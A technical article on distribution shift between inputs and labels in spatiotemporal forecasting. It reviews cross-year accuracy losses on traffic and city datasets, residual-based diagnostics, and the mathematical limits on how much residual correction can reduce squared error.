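# Distribution shift between inputs and labels in spatiotemporal forecasting, and what residual correction can compensate for

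## The forecasting task and the kinds of shift

Spatiotemporal forecasting predicts future values at many connected places from measurements of their recent past. The places, called nodes, may be road sensors, air-quality stations or electricity meters, and the forecasts are used for traffic control, pollution warnings and power planning. A forecasting model learns from an archive of measurements and then makes predictions from later data. Its accuracy falls when the relation between past and future differs from the one in the archive. A second problem is that two nearly identical pasts can lead to very different futures even within the archive. The two problems look much the same on a plot, and the literature often uses the same terms for both.

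### Inputs, labels and errors

Let x_t be the readings at all N nodes at time step t. The model receives an input window of the last T steps, X = (x_{t−T+1}, …, x_t), and must predict the label, Y = (x_{t+1}, …, x_{t+H}), where H is the horizon. It also receives a graph, given as an N × N adjacency matrix of weights. The weights are larger for more closely linked nodes and are often computed from the distances between them. Training chooses the model's parameters to make the forecast Ŷ close to Y on average over the archive.

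*A General ReLearner* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical set-up. For traffic, it takes 12 steps as input and forecasts the next 12, which is an hour each way when readings come every five minutes. For air quality, it uses 24 and 24. Its traffic networks have between 170 and 8,600 sensors. The first 60% of the record is for training, the next 20% for tuning and the last 20% for testing, so the test data always come from a later period than the training data. Inputs and labels are also stretches of the same series, so a traffic reading that is in the label now will be in an input window an hour from now. Textbook definitions of shift were mostly written for problems where inputs and labels are different kinds of thing, so some of them fit forecasting badly.

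Four error measures recur, each an average over all nodes and steps scored, with y the true value and ŷ the forecast:

- MAE, mean absolute error: the average of |y − ŷ|, in the units of the data.
- RMSE, root mean squared error: the square root of the average of (y − ŷ)², in the same units, with more weight on large errors.
- MAPE, mean absolute percentage error: the average of |y − ŷ| / |y|, which explodes when true values are near zero.
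- Standardised MSE: the average of ((y − ŷ)/σ)², where σ is the standard deviation of the training data; it has no units.

Standardised errors can make a model look more accurate than it is. In *Exploring Progress in Multivariate Time Series Forecasting*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured PatchTST's errors on the electricity-transformer dataset ETTh1 on both the standardised and original scales. Its standardised MSE was 0.432, but on the original scale its forecasts were off by 64% on average.

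### Spatial modules, temporal modules and node embeddings

Most spatiotemporal neural networks combine two modules. A temporal module, such as a recurrent network, a convolution over time or an attention layer, summarises each node's window as a list of numbers. A spatial module then updates each node's summary with an average or sum of its neighbours' summaries, weighted by the strength of the links. After two or three rounds of updates, a node's summary reflects conditions in the surrounding area, and a final layer turns it into H forecasts. *Taming Local Effects in Graph-based Spatiotemporal Forecasting* (Cini, Marisca and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes networks that complete all temporal processing before spatial processing from networks that mix the two at every step.

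In both designs, all nodes share one set of weights. The model therefore needs less training data and can run on sensors that were not in the training set. But two nodes with the same input window and the same surroundings get the same forecast, even if they usually behave differently afterward.

A node embedding is the common remedy. Each node gets a short list of trainable numbers, which the model takes as input along with the measurements. The numbers start out random, and training adjusts them to encode whatever about the node helps the forecast. The best-known example is STID, the model from *Spatial-Temporal Identity* (2022). It attaches three embeddings to each node's window, one each for the node, the time of day and the day of the week, and passes the result through a plain feed-forward network, without using a graph. This design is meant to address what the paper calls the indistinguishability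 of samples, meaning that samples with similar histories can have different futures, whether they come from two sensors or from one sensor at different times.

Cini and colleagues measured how much such identifiers improve forecasts. On PEMS-BAY, a standard traffic benchmark, a network with fully shared weights had an MAE of 1.72 and about 47,000 weights. Adding node embeddings reduced the error to 1.58 with some 15,000 more weights. Giving every sensor its own input and output layers took 528,000 weights and reduced the error only to 1.70. A separate recurrent network for each sensor took 11 million weights and had an error of 1.91, worse than the shared model. On METR-LA, another traffic benchmark, embeddings cut the error from 3.35 to 3.07. So a good part of what the shared model lacked was information about which sensor the data came from. Shao and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion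 by comparing datasets. They find that graph-based models help only where many nodes have similar histories and different futures. The drawback of an embedding is that it belongs to one node, so a new sensor has none until someone fits it on data from that sensor.

### Shifts between training and use

The standard taxonomy of distribution shift starts from the joint distribution of inputs and labels, P(X, Y), which factors as P(Y|X) P(X) or as P(X|Y) P(Y). P(X) describes how often each input window occurs, and P(Y|X) describes what follows a given window. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of models that track what students know, sorts shifts by which factor changes.

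Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays fixed. It is harmful because a model learns the relation only in the region covered by its training windows and may extrapolate badly outside it. *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (Huang, Ma and Michailidis, 2026) lists seasonal fluctuation, changed operating conditions and sensor replacement or recalibration as typical causes. Recalibration, however, can also change P(Y|X). Suppose that traffic an hour ahead is always the current count plus 20, and that a recalibrated sensor now reads 10% high. If the labels come from the same sensor, they are also 10% high, so the rule in the new units is the current reading plus 22. P(Y|X) has changed even though the traffic behaves as before. Recalibration is a pure covariate shift only if the sensor supplies inputs and not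 labels, or if the relation is proportional.

Label shift is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays fixed. The idea suits problems such as diagnosis, where the label (a disease) produces the input (symptoms) and an epidemic changes how common the disease is. It is of little use in forecasting, because the inputs come before the labels and the labels soon become inputs. A change in P(Y) is also poor evidence of which kind of shift occurred. P(Y) is the average of P(Y|X) over the input windows that occur, so a change in either P(X) or P(Y|X) will usually change it. *Drift Happens* (2026), a study of how neural networks cope with data that drift over time, uses "label shift" more broadly to mean any change in P(Y).

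Conditional shift, or concept drift, is a change in P(Y|X), so the same input window now has a different distribution of future values. Huang and colleagues name interventions and regime changes as causes. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) gives an example from traffic signals, where the same number of vehicles in each lane can be followed by very different traffic over the next few minutes once the wider traffic pattern has changed. Conditional shift directly affects what a forecaster has learned, because the forecaster estimates P(Y|X). Several papers define it with P(X) held constant to separate it from other types of shift, but *Drift Happens* notes that the types usually occur together in practice.

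Whether a given change counts as conditional shift also depends on what the model can see. Zhao, Liu and Prakash (2025), in *Tackling Time-Series Forecasting Generalization via Mitigating Concept Drift*, point out that the input window often holds too little information to determine the target. Let Z be something the model does not observe, say rain. Then

P(Y|X) = Σ_z P(Y|X, Z = z) P(Z = z|X).

If rain becomes more common for the same input window, the distribution of future traffic given that window changes, even though the effect of rain on traffic does not. If rainfall is added to the inputs, the same event becomes a covariate shift, which a model trained on enough wet days can handle.

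When a forecast covers many nodes, the distribution can shift across space as well as over time. *Reversible Residual Normalization Alleviates Spatio-Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) defines the problem as a difference between two time steps in the distribution of the future given the past and the graph. *STRAP* (2025) also counts changes to the graph itself as a separate, spatial shift. Practical examples include ageing sensors and seasonal patterns (*Learning with Calibration*, 2025), as well as models moved to new cities, growing sensor networks and missing observations (*VaryST*, 2026).

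### Shift from a window to its own horizon

In *Dish-TS*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2023) instead distinguish two kinds of shift within a single series, using some distance d between the distributions of values in two windows and a small threshold δ. Intra-space shift means that two input windows, at times u and v, differ: d(input_u, input_v) > δ. Inter-space shift means that an input window differs from the horizon that directly follows it: d(input_u, output_u) > δ. They argue that most earlier work dealt with intra-space shift and assumed that a window and its horizon share the same mean and spread. Their method therefore estimates one level and scale for the input window and another for the horizon.

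Inter-space shift is easy to mistake for conditional shift. Inter-space shift is a difference in level or spread between the input and the label, while conditional shift is a change in what follows a given input. Suppose a road averages 40 vehicles in the hour before the morning peak and 120 in the hour after. The level triples between input and label every weekday, so the inter-space shift is large, but the relation between the two hours is the same from week to week and a model can learn it. Even a single paper can use these terms inconsistently. Zhao and colleagues define "temporal shift" as a change over time in marginal distributions such as P(X), but illustrate it with a difference between the target's past window and its horizon, which Fan and colleagues call inter-space shift.

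### Input-label deviation

Ma and colleagues use the term input-label deviation for individual samples whose inputs and labels do not correspond in the way a model would predict. The deviation is spatial when two nodes have nearly the same input window but clearly different labels, or clearly different windows but nearly the same label. It is temporal when a single node's behaviour changes abruptly. They stress that deviation is distinct from a shift between training and test data and can occur even when every sample comes from one unchanging distribution. Their method, ReLearner, trains a network to correct for these mismatches.

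The reason is elementary. Draw two samples independently from a fixed distribution and suppose that both have the input x. The expected squared difference between their labels is

E[(Y₁ − Y₂)² | X₁ = X₂ = x] = 2 Var(Y | X = x).

Unless the input window determines the future exactly, labels vary for a given input, and some pairs with the same input will have labels that lie far apart. Different inputs with similar labels arise even more easily, since nearly every road is quiet at three in the morning, whatever its traffic was like the evening before. These cases don't imply an error, because a function can map many inputs to one output, but Ma and colleagues argue that they encourage redundant learning. Abrupt breaks can occur even in a stationary process, such as one where accidents happen with the same small probability every day.

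Conditional shift describes a difference between two distributions, one for each period or place, while input-label deviation describes particular samples. Shuffling the whole record, so that training and test sets both contain samples from every month, removes any shift between the two sets but keeps every pair of similar inputs with different labels. Conditional shift and deviation can be confused because the first produces the second once periods are pooled. If the relation between inputs and labels changed in June, for example, the pooled record contains May and July windows with similar inputs but different labels. Deviation alone, however, does not prove conditional shift.

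Some definitions make this distinction less clear. Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization*, count any difference in P(Y|X) between two sets of users or periods as conditional shift, so a lasting difference between two sensors qualifies even if neither sensor's P(Y|X) changes over time. Their example shows similar input windows from one electricity customer followed by different horizons, which is equally consistent with a changed P(Y|X) and with two draws from an unchanged one.

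To find samples that deviate temporally, Ma and colleagues took those whose mean level rises by more than 75% from input to label. For spatial deviation, they took pairs of nodes whose inputs rank in the top 20% for similarity and whose labels rank in the bottom 5%. On LargeST-SD, a set of 716 Californian highway sensors, the graph-convolution model STGCN had an MAE of 27.67 on the temporal samples and 29.43 on the spatial ones, compared with 19.53 over the whole test set. The gap is hard to interpret because the rules select samples by their outcomes, and even the best possible forecaster would do badly on cases picked because the future turned out unusual. The 75% rule can also include ordinary rush hours, when traffic rises steeply but quite predictably.

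### Two sensors that read 100

Suppose two sensors have identical input windows, both ending at a count of 100 vehicles. An hour later, one counts 140 and the other 60. A model that cannot distinguish the sensors must give both the same forecast. If it minimises squared error, it predicts the average, 100, and is off by 40 at each sensor. MAE and RMSE are then both 40, and MAPE is about 48%. With a training standard deviation of 50, the standardised MSE is 0.64.

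Even here, the best common forecast depends on the error measure. Any common forecast between 60 and 140 gives the same MAE of 40. MAPE is lowest, at 29%, when the forecast is 60 for both, because the same absolute error is a larger percentage of a low true value.

An embedding that identifies each sensor can reduce this error to zero if, at this hour, traffic rises every day on the first sensor's road and falls every day on the second's. A time-of-day embedding does the same for a single sensor that reads 100 both before the morning peak and after the evening peak. Readings from neighbouring nodes or a longer input window may also distinguish the cases.

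None of this helps if an accident caused the gap. Suppose both sensors normally read 100, but a crash after the forecast was issued diverts 40 vehicles from one road to the other. Forecasting 100 for both was right, and the error of 40 at each sensor was unavoidable with the information available. If a model memorised the crash and predicted 140 and 60 the next day, it would be off by 40 at each sensor on a normal afternoon. Results from Ma and colleagues are consistent with this. STID, which uses embeddings, had a lower MAE than STGCN on spatially deviating samples (25.78 against 29.43), but only a slightly lower one on abrupt rises (27.06 against 27.67). The two models also differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

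Conditional shift is a third possibility. Suppose the difference between the sensors holds for years and the embedding learns it. The city then reverses a one-way system, so traffic at this hour now falls on the first road and rises on the second. The inputs are still 100 and 100, but the model predicts 140 and 60 while the sensors measure 60 and 140. The error is 80 at each sensor, twice that of a model that had never learned to distinguish them.

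## How much accuracy is lost when the relation changes

When researchers test a trained forecaster on data from a year later, its error sometimes stays the same and sometimes more than quadruples. The result depends on the place, the model, and what else differs between the two tests.

### The same places a year later

In *SeoulMMOD*, Yu, Jo and colleagues (2026) forecast hourly trips between Seoul's 25 districts 24 hours ahead, using data from the previous 24 hours. They trained five models on 2024 data and tested them on 2025 data. MAE rose by 11% for iTransformer, which handles one pair of districts at a time, and by 18% to 21% for the other four. The MAE of the most accurate model, the transformer STAEformer, rose from 21.37 to 25.83 trips. The ranking of the five models did not change.

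The 2024 and 2025 errors are not fully comparable. The 2024 error comes from models trained on the first 70% of that year and tested on its last 20%, roughly late October to December. The 2025 error comes from models trained on all of 2024 and tested on a full year. The season does not explain the rise, since STAEformer's error was 25.75 in the fall of 2025 and 25.56 in the winter. The extra training data should have helped the models tested on 2025, so the true loss may be slightly larger than the table of results shows.

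Accuracy losses varied much more on Californian highways. In *Robust Traffic Forecasting against Spatial Shift over Years*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) took four standard sets of flow sensors and collected readings from the same sensors a year later. They trained models on the original year and tested them on the same dates in both years. The MAE of Graph WaveNet, a graph network that learns some of its own links between sensors, rose from 14.37 to 16.14 on PEMS03, from 18.53 to 33.16 on PEMS04, and from 14.55 to 34.86 on PEMS08. On PEMS04, the error of an LSTM, a recurrent network that here used no information from neighbouring sensors, rose only from 23.42 to 24.26. Its error was about five vehicles higher than Graph WaveNet's in the first year and about nine lower in the second. The test periods on PEMS04 and PEMS08 last only 12 days, so a single unusual week could change these results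 considerably.

The same group compared six kinds of city data in *Evaluating the Generalization Ability of Spatiotemporal Model in Urban Scenario* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024). In one comparison, they removed only the node embeddings from STID. The table gives the MAE of both versions on the same dates in the training year and the following year.

| Data | Years | STID, same year | STID, next year | No node embedding, same year | No node embedding, next year |
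|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service requests, New York | 2019, 2020 | 2.09 | 2.61 | 2.19 | 2.69 |
| Bike trips, Chicago | 2019, 2020 | 1.30 | 1.91 | 1.37 | 1.92 |
| Traffic flow, California | 2016, 2017 | 14.27 | 36.76 | 16.07 | 16.23 |
| Pedestrians, Zurich | 2019, 2020 | 27.85 | 38.54 | 33.36 | 36.39 |
| Traffic speed, New York | 2019, 2020 | 4.65 | 6.19 | 5.26 | 4.47 |
| Taxi trips, Chicago | 2013, 2014 | 13.73 | 19.74 | 16.47 | 22.22 |

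(The paper's own text dates the bike trips to 2013 and 2014, which conflicts with its summary of the data.)

Node embeddings improved forecasts on all six datasets in the training year. A year later they made forecasts worse on three, and on Californian flow they more than doubled the error. We would expect this if an embedding stores how a sensor used to behave, as in the example of the reversed one-way system. But embeddings can't be the only weak point, because STGCN has none and still did worst of all on the Californian data, where its error rose from 15.76 to 69.17.

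Wang and colleagues attribute the losses to changed relations between sensors, and the LSTM's stability fits that explanation. The same pattern would appear if the operator had moved or recalibrated some detectors, or if the two years' files listed the sensors in a different order. Checking whether each sensor's daily profile still resembles its earlier one would help distinguish these explanations.

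Accuracy in the training year is a poor predictor of accuracy a year later. The Graph WaveNet models trained on 2016 PEMS08 data in the two papers had similar same-year errors, 14.55 and 14.66, but a year later their errors were 34.86 and 25.41, respectively.

Some models stay accurate without retraining. *Reconstructing hourly traffic on every street of a capital* (2026) describes a graph neural network for Paris that estimates traffic at hidden counters from readings at the others. Without retraining, its relative error in January to August 2026 stayed within the range for the same months of 2022 to 2025, except in January and February, when it was just above. This is a demanding comparison because the model was trained on the earlier years. But the model fills in present values, and its accuracy is easier to sustain than a forecast's if traffic on neighbouring streets keeps rising and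 falling together. Also, only 1,376 of the 1,579 counters were still reporting, and the ones that dropped out may have been the troublesome ones.

### The 2020 lockdowns

On the New York speed data, both STAEformer and the LSTM did worst in 2021, not in the first pandemic spring of 2020. Wang and colleagues trained the models on the spring of 2019 and tested them from mid-May onward in each of the next three years. STAEformer's MAE was 4.70 in 2019, 6.15 in 2020, 7.16 in 2021 and 6.02 in 2022. The LSTM's MAE over the same years was 5.19, 4.50, 6.07 and 5.54, so its error was 13% lower in 2020 than in the year it had trained on.

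A likely reason is that emptier roads have steadier speeds. Part of any forecast error comes from the spread of outcomes that can follow the same input. A disruption can shrink this spread even while it changes the relation the model learned, so a lower error does not prove that the relation held.

A model's error can rise on one measure and fall on another. In Wang and colleagues' comparison of city data, STID's MAE on New York speeds rose by 33% between 2019 and 2020, while its MAPE fell from 25.9% to 24.4%. On service requests, its MAE rose by 25% and its MAPE fell from 60.1% to 56.4%, in a year when the number of requests reportedly dropped by 28%. None of these tests separates the effect of the lockdown from the effects of other changes that year.

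### The shifted San Diego split

Several papers on robust forecasting use the same test, built from the San Diego part of LargeST, which covers 2017 to 2021. The test comes from STONE, a method for training models to withstand shift. According to *Learning with Calibration*, training uses January to August 2019, tuning uses September and October 2019, and testing uses November and December 2020. The test also hides a random 10% of the nodes and adds new ones, equal in number to 10%, 15% or 20% of the training nodes.

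This combines at least four changes. The test months never occur in the training data, so the model is tested on Thanksgiving and Christmas traffic without having been trained on either. That is largely a covariate shift if the date is an input, and may look like a conditional shift if it isn't. Pandemic conditions also differed between the two periods, and southern California was under a new stay-at-home order for most of December 2020, which could have changed both how often each traffic level occurred and what followed it. New nodes add a spatial shift because the model has no history or fitted embedding for them. Hiding nodes removes information, so the distribution of future traffic given the remaining inputs changes even if traffic behaves exactly as before.

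A rise in error on this split is a real loss, and a deployed system might well face all four changes at once, but the results don't show which changes a method handles. The gains that *Learning with Calibration* reports here are larger than in its ordinary tests, but they could come entirely from predicting a better overall level for the pandemic months. LargeST has the data to test the changes separately. Testing the original nodes in November and December 2019 would measure the effect of the season, and testing the same nodes a year later would add the effect of the pandemic year. Further tests could then introduce new nodes and hidden nodes one at a time.

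### Shift, undertraining or noise

A model's error may be large in a new period because the relation has changed, because the model never learned it properly, or because the new period is harder to predict. A useful test is to train one model on the archive period and another on the later period, with the same amount of data, and to score both on held-out data from both periods.

If period B is only noisier than period A, a model trained on A and a model trained on B will do about equally badly on B. An undertrained model already does poorly on held-out data from A, and longer training or a better design improves its forecasts in both periods. Under conditional shift, each model is more accurate on the period it was trained on, even when the comparison includes only input windows that are common in both periods. If the A model is less accurate than the B model only on windows that were rare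 in A, covariate shift is the better explanation.

*STRAP* reports results that approximate half of this test. On a stream of energy data, a model trained only at the start had an MAE of 10.63, against 5.21 for one retrained as the stream went on, so newer data could have avoided about half of the old model's error. On air quality the figures were 23.61 and 24.17. That difference is well within the variation between runs and gives no sign that the old model was out of date, though the retrained model may have gained from fresh data and lost as much from having too little of it.

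The cross-year results above include no retrained model for comparison, but a simpler model can sometimes serve instead. On Californian traffic flow in the second year, full STID had an error of 36.76 vehicles, compared with 16.23 for STID without node embeddings, so at least 20 vehicles of the full model's error were not noise.

One can also examine the relation without a forecasting model. *Do Time Series Foundation Model Benchmarks Hide Regime-Dependent Failures?* (2026) uses a baseline that records, for each sensor, the speeds that followed a given current speed in the training data. Building the same record from later data and comparing the two would show whether the distribution of future speeds had changed for the same current speed. This test is crude because a single reading leaves out much of the relevant input, and a change in how often it rains would also shift the distribution.

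### Correlation left in the residuals

Residuals offer further evidence. If a model has used everything in its inputs, the sign of its latest one-step residual at a sensor should not help to predict the sign of the next. Zambon and Alippi (2022), in *AZ-whiteness Test*, turn this idea into a test that covers time and space together. They link each residual to the residuals of neighbouring nodes at the same step and to the same node's residual at the next step. For single-valued residuals e and link weights w, the statistic is

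C = Σ w_ij sign(e_i e_j) / √(Σ w_ij²),

where the sums run over all linked pairs. If the residuals are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, each sign is a fair coin toss and C approximately follows a standard normal distribution. A value beyond ±1.96 rejects independence at the 5% level. Because only signs matter, the residuals need not follow a normal distribution, and a few huge errors can't dominate the result.

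With many sensors, the test becomes very sensitive. Suppose there are 10,000 links of equal weight, each joining consecutive residuals at one node, and the signs agree on 5,200 of them. Then C = (5,200 − 4,800)/100 = 4, which is a decisive rejection. But if the residuals are normally distributed, 52% agreement corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.06, and using each residual to predict the next would reduce the squared error by about 0.4%.

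Rejection can also occur without a flaw in the model. Two 12-step-ahead forecasts issued one step apart share 11 steps of unforeseen events, so their errors correlate even when both forecasts are as good as possible. One-step residuals avoid this problem. Correlation between neighbours at the same moment is harder to interpret, because an unforeseeable storm can shift readings at many sensors in the same direction. Correlation over time at a single node is better evidence that the model missed something.

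Finding correlated residuals does not identify their cause, because an undertrained model leaves them even when the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. Comparing held-out data from the archive with data from the later period helps distinguish the causes. If the residuals are correlated in both, the model missed something from the start, whereas a correlation that appears only in the later period points to a change.

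### Residuals that depend on context

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibration of Time-Series Forecasting*, ask whether residuals depend on the circumstances of the forecast. Their detector, Reconditionor, groups residuals by context, such as the stretch of the record they come from or the phase of a daily cycle. It then estimates the mutual information between residual and context, that is, how much knowing one says about the other. The calculation treats the residuals as normally distributed, both overall and within each context. If context c occurs with frequency p_c, and σ and σ_c are the standard deviations of the residuals overall and within that context, the score comes to

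δ = Σ_c p_c ln(σ/σ_c).

If residuals average +10 by day and −10 by night, with a standard deviation of 10 in each half, the overall standard deviation is 14.1 and δ is 0.35. If both averages are zero but the standard deviation is 15 by day and 5 by night, δ is still 0.26, although the forecasts are right on average in both halves and daytime traffic is just more variable. Concluding that forecasts are biased therefore requires checking the average residuals as well as δ.

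Residuals that differ between periods of the record suggest a change over time. If they instead depend on the hour in the same way every month, this suggests that the model was undertrained and never learned the daily cycle, rather than that the cycle changed. With many small groups, some dependence will also appear by chance, and shuffling the context labels (such as period or hour) and recomputing the score shows how much.

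Chen and colleagues pair the Reconditionor detector with an adaptation method, SOLID. For each new input window, SOLID finds past windows with a similar context, meaning they are recent, fall at a similar phase of the cycle and have similar values. It briefly fine-tunes the model's final layer on these examples before forecasting. Only windows whose outcomes have already been observed can serve as examples. They found larger improvements where Reconditionor had detected strong dependence on context, which supports using it to judge when adaptation is worthwhile.

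### Cases picked by their outcome

Scoring a model only on cases where a sudden change occurred is a misleading way to measure the accuracy lost to such changes. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2017) explains why for extreme events such as storms and recessions. Critics often judge forecasters only on the disasters that occurred, which makes a forecaster who always predicts disaster look excellent.

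An evaluation restricted to surges can favor a model that is much worse overall. Suppose the same input window is followed by traffic of 100 vehicles on 90 days and 200 vehicles on ten, with nothing in the input to tell the days apart. Over all 100 days, a model that always predicts 100 has an MAE of 10, and one that always predicts 180 has an MAE of 74. On the ten surge days, the first model is off by 100 and the second by only 20, so the second would rank far ahead, even though it is off by 80 on each of the other 90 days.

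Selecting days by outcome changes which forecast scores best. Under squared error, the best forecast over all days is the average, 110. Over the selected days it is 200, but no forecaster knows in advance that a surge will happen. Lerch and colleagues show that the problem extends to forecasts of whole distributions. A scoring rule that normally rewards honest forecasts generally stops doing so once its scores are weighted by the outcome.

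Ma and colleagues test ReLearner on deviating samples that were also picked by outcome. These include sharp falls as well as rises, so a model can't score well simply by predicting too high. But a model that exaggerates every slight sign of a rise or fall could still do well on both.

A researcher can safely select which forecasts to score by anything known when they were issued, such as whether it was raining, whether it was eight in the morning, or whether traffic was rising in the input window. The best overall forecaster will still be the best within each group. Selecting lockdown weeks is also safe if the dates come from the public order, but not if the researcher chooses the weeks after seeing where traffic departed most from the forecast.

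## What part of an error a correction can remove

A correction can use only information available when the forecast is made. For squared error, this sets an exact limit on how much of the error any correction can remove.

### The limit for squared error

For one node and one future time step, let Y be the true value, f the forecast and R = Y − f the residual. Let I be everything available at the time of the forecast: the input window X, the forecast itself, and perhaps the date, the weather and past errors. A correction is a number c computed from I, and the corrected forecast is f + c.

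Let m = E[R|I] be the average residual over all occasions with the same information. Writing R − c as (R − m) + (m − c), squaring and averaging gives

E[(R − c)²] = E[Var(R|I)] + E[(m − c)²].

The cross-term is zero because, for given I, m − c is constant and R − m averages to zero. Only the second term depends on c, and it is zero when c = m, so the best correction is E[R|I]. This correction removes E[(E[R|I])²] from the original squared error and leaves E[Var(R|I)].

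Since I includes the forecast, Var(R|I) equals Var(Y|I), so the error left after the best correction depends on the data and the available information, not on the backbone. In *Corrected Forecast Combinations*, Liu and Vasnev (2026) prove that the best correction turns every forecast built from the same information into the same forecast, E[Y|I]. They also note that E[R|I] is unknown in practice, and that correcting with an estimate of it can make the forecast worse.

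In the earlier example, two sensors both read 100 and then diverge to 140 and 60. A correction that uses only the input window cannot reduce the error, because the average residual given that window is zero. If the gap recurs every day and the correction also uses the sensor's identity, E[R|I] is +40 for one sensor and −40 for the other, and the correction can remove the whole squared error of 1,600.

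### What a gain reveals

Suppose that f(X) already equals E[Y|X] under current conditions. Then E[R|X] is zero for every input window, and a correction that sees only X can gain nothing. Feeding it the forecast as well makes no difference, because the forecast is itself computed from X. So if a correction lowers squared error by more than chance would explain, the backbone fits the relation poorly, the relation has moved since training, or the correction has information that the backbone lacked. More than one of these may hold. (A backbone trained on absolute error is an exception, because it does not aim at E[Y|X] in the first place.)

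In *MORA*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found errors that can be predicted from X alone. They froze several trained forecasters and fitted a linear probe to predict the average residual over the horizon from the slow components of the input window. When they grouped test samples by the probe's output, the groups with higher predicted residuals generally had higher actual ones. The probe used only information that the forecasters already had, so these errors suggest a poor fit or a changed relation between inputs and labels. The full correction method also receives the time of day and can use a daily and weekly template fitted on the training data. Backbones such as DLinear, a simple linear model, do not take the time as an input, so the method's gains may come partly from new information.

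A correction can also produce a gain partly because the backbone is unusually weak. *Local and Global Recursive Ridge Regression for Online Residual Correction* (2026) corrects a compact version of the transformer PatchTST that lacks instance normalisation. This step removes each window's own level before forecasting and restores it afterwards. Before correction, the backbone had a higher error than DLinear on the electricity-transformer datasets. The paper acknowledges that part of the correction may only compensate for level shifts that normalisation would have removed.

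Past errors are a less obvious source of new information. *TEFL* (Huang, Fang et al., 2026) shows that a forecaster can be the best possible for its input window and still leave predictable residuals. Its example is a hidden level that a sensor measures with noise, and a forecaster that sees only the latest reading. The proof concerns nonlinear dynamics, but a linear case shows the same effect. Suppose the level varies around a known average with variance 100 and a correlation of 0.9 from one step to the next, and each reading adds independent noise with variance 25. The best forecast of the next reading is the average plus 0.72 times the latest reading's distance from it, and has a mean squared error of 60.2. Consecutive residuals have a correlation of −0.19, so adding −0.19 times the last residual to the forecast reduces the mean squared error by about 4%.

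This works because the last residual depends on the reading before the latest one, which is not in the forecaster's input. A forecaster given both readings would reduce the squared error by about 7%, so in this case a longer input window is better than the correction. The correction's sign is negative because a high last residual may be mostly measurement noise, which has also pushed the current forecast up. Adding back part of the last error, as many corrections do, would make the forecast worse here.

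### How large a correction should be

Let g be a proposed correction and s the scale at which it is applied. The squared error becomes

E[(R − sg)²] = E[R²] − 2s E[Rg] + s² E[g²].

This is a parabola in s with its minimum at s* = E[Rg]/E[g²], where the correction removes (E[Rg])²/E[g²] of the squared error. At scale s, the squared error changes by E[g²] · s(s − 2s*), so the correction helps between zero and 2s* and does harm beyond that. *The Forecast After the Forecast* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also states this result. If s* is 0.4, for instance, applying 40% of the correction is ideal, and applying all of it is worse than leaving the forecast alone. If s* is negative, any positive scale does harm.

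Estimation noise is a common reason for s* to be below 1. Suppose g equals the ideal correction m plus an estimation error u that averages zero and is unrelated to both m and the current residual. Then

s* = E[m²] / (E[m²] + E[u²]).

When the estimation error has a larger mean square than the ideal correction, s* falls below one half and applying g in full raises the forecast error. Shrinking g towards zero prevents this, but choosing the right amount requires an estimate of how reliable g is.

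The scale rule may also help reconcile the probe results of Li and colleagues with an apparently opposite finding. In *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes*, Kim, Byun and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the average residuals of frozen DLinear models on five datasets from summary statistics of the input window. Their predictions did worse than a constant on every dataset, with a cross-validated R² between −0.15 and −0.82 for the median channel. Sorting samples into groups tests whether a prediction has the right direction, while R² also penalises a wrong size. A prediction with the right direction but more than twice the right size would therefore pass the sorting test and still have a negative R². The two studies also used different features and data, and either difference could account for the disagreement.

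Li and colleagues give an exact formula for how much a signal p, computed from the input window, can reduce squared error beyond the best constant correction. If R is the average residual over the horizon, the extra reduction is Cov(R, p)²/Var(p), which equals the squared correlation between R and p times the variance of R. A correlation of 0.1 therefore removes 1% of that variance. Estimating the slope from n independent samples adds an error of roughly 1/n of the variance, so about 100 samples are needed for the reduction to offset the added error. If a correction needs 100 coefficients to achieve the same 1% reduction, it needs about 10,000 samples. Five-minute data provide 288 windows a day, but neighbouring windows share almost all their readings and count for far fewer independent samples.

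### A constant bias

Suppose a forecast is on average 2 vehicles too low and its residuals have a standard deviation of 10. The mean squared error is 2² + 10² = 104. Adding 2 to every forecast lowers it to 100, a 3.8% reduction.

In practice the bias has to be estimated from past errors. The mean of n independent past errors has a variance of 100/n around the true bias, so a forecast corrected with that mean has an expected squared error of 100 + 100/n. This is lower than the uncorrected forecast's 104 only when n exceeds 25. With five past errors the expected squared error is 120, 15% worse than without a correction, and with 100 it is 101. In general, the correction helps only when n exceeds the noise variance divided by the squared bias.

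Shrinking the correction helps when there are few past errors to estimate it from. With 25 past errors, the full correction gains nothing, but applying half of it reduces the squared error from 104 to 102. More past errors are needed when they are correlated. If they came from an earlier stretch of data in which each error had a correlation of 0.9 with the next, it would take about 465 of them for the full correction to break even. That is nearly 39 hours of five-minute readings, compared with about two hours for 25.

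If the bias changes after the correction is fitted, the correction can increase the error. When the new bias is b, a correction of exactly 2 leaves a squared error of 100 + (b − 2)², while the uncorrected forecast has 100 + b². The correction therefore hurts whenever b is below 1, half the former bias. With the correction, the squared error is 104 instead of 100 if the bias has disappeared, and 116 instead of 104 if it has reversed to −2. A correction estimated from 100 past errors adds another 1 to the squared error through its own noise, so it hurts whenever b is below 1.25.

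Kim and colleagues fitted a corrector on held-out data, froze it, and applied it to DLinear's forecasts. It reduced the squared error by 7.5% on ETTm2, an electricity-transformer dataset, but raised it by 5.2% on Weather.

A correction based only on recent errors can follow a changing bias, but it is noisier. Economists have long used this method, which they call intercept correction, for forecasts that keep returning to an outdated level. How much it helps depends strongly on the size of the change. If the bias jumps to 20 while the standard deviation of the noise stays at 10, correcting with a single error from after the jump reduces the next forecast's expected squared error from 500 to 200. If the bias is only 2, the correction has to average more than 25 errors to improve the forecast, and the bias may have changed again by then.

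One remedy is to leave estimated biases uncorrected when they fall below a threshold. *Bias-Corrected Adaptive Conformal Inference for Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting* (2026) does this when constructing prediction intervals. On stable data, where the estimated bias was only noise, the threshold blocked more than 96% of corrections. It would also block the correction of a small bias that is real.

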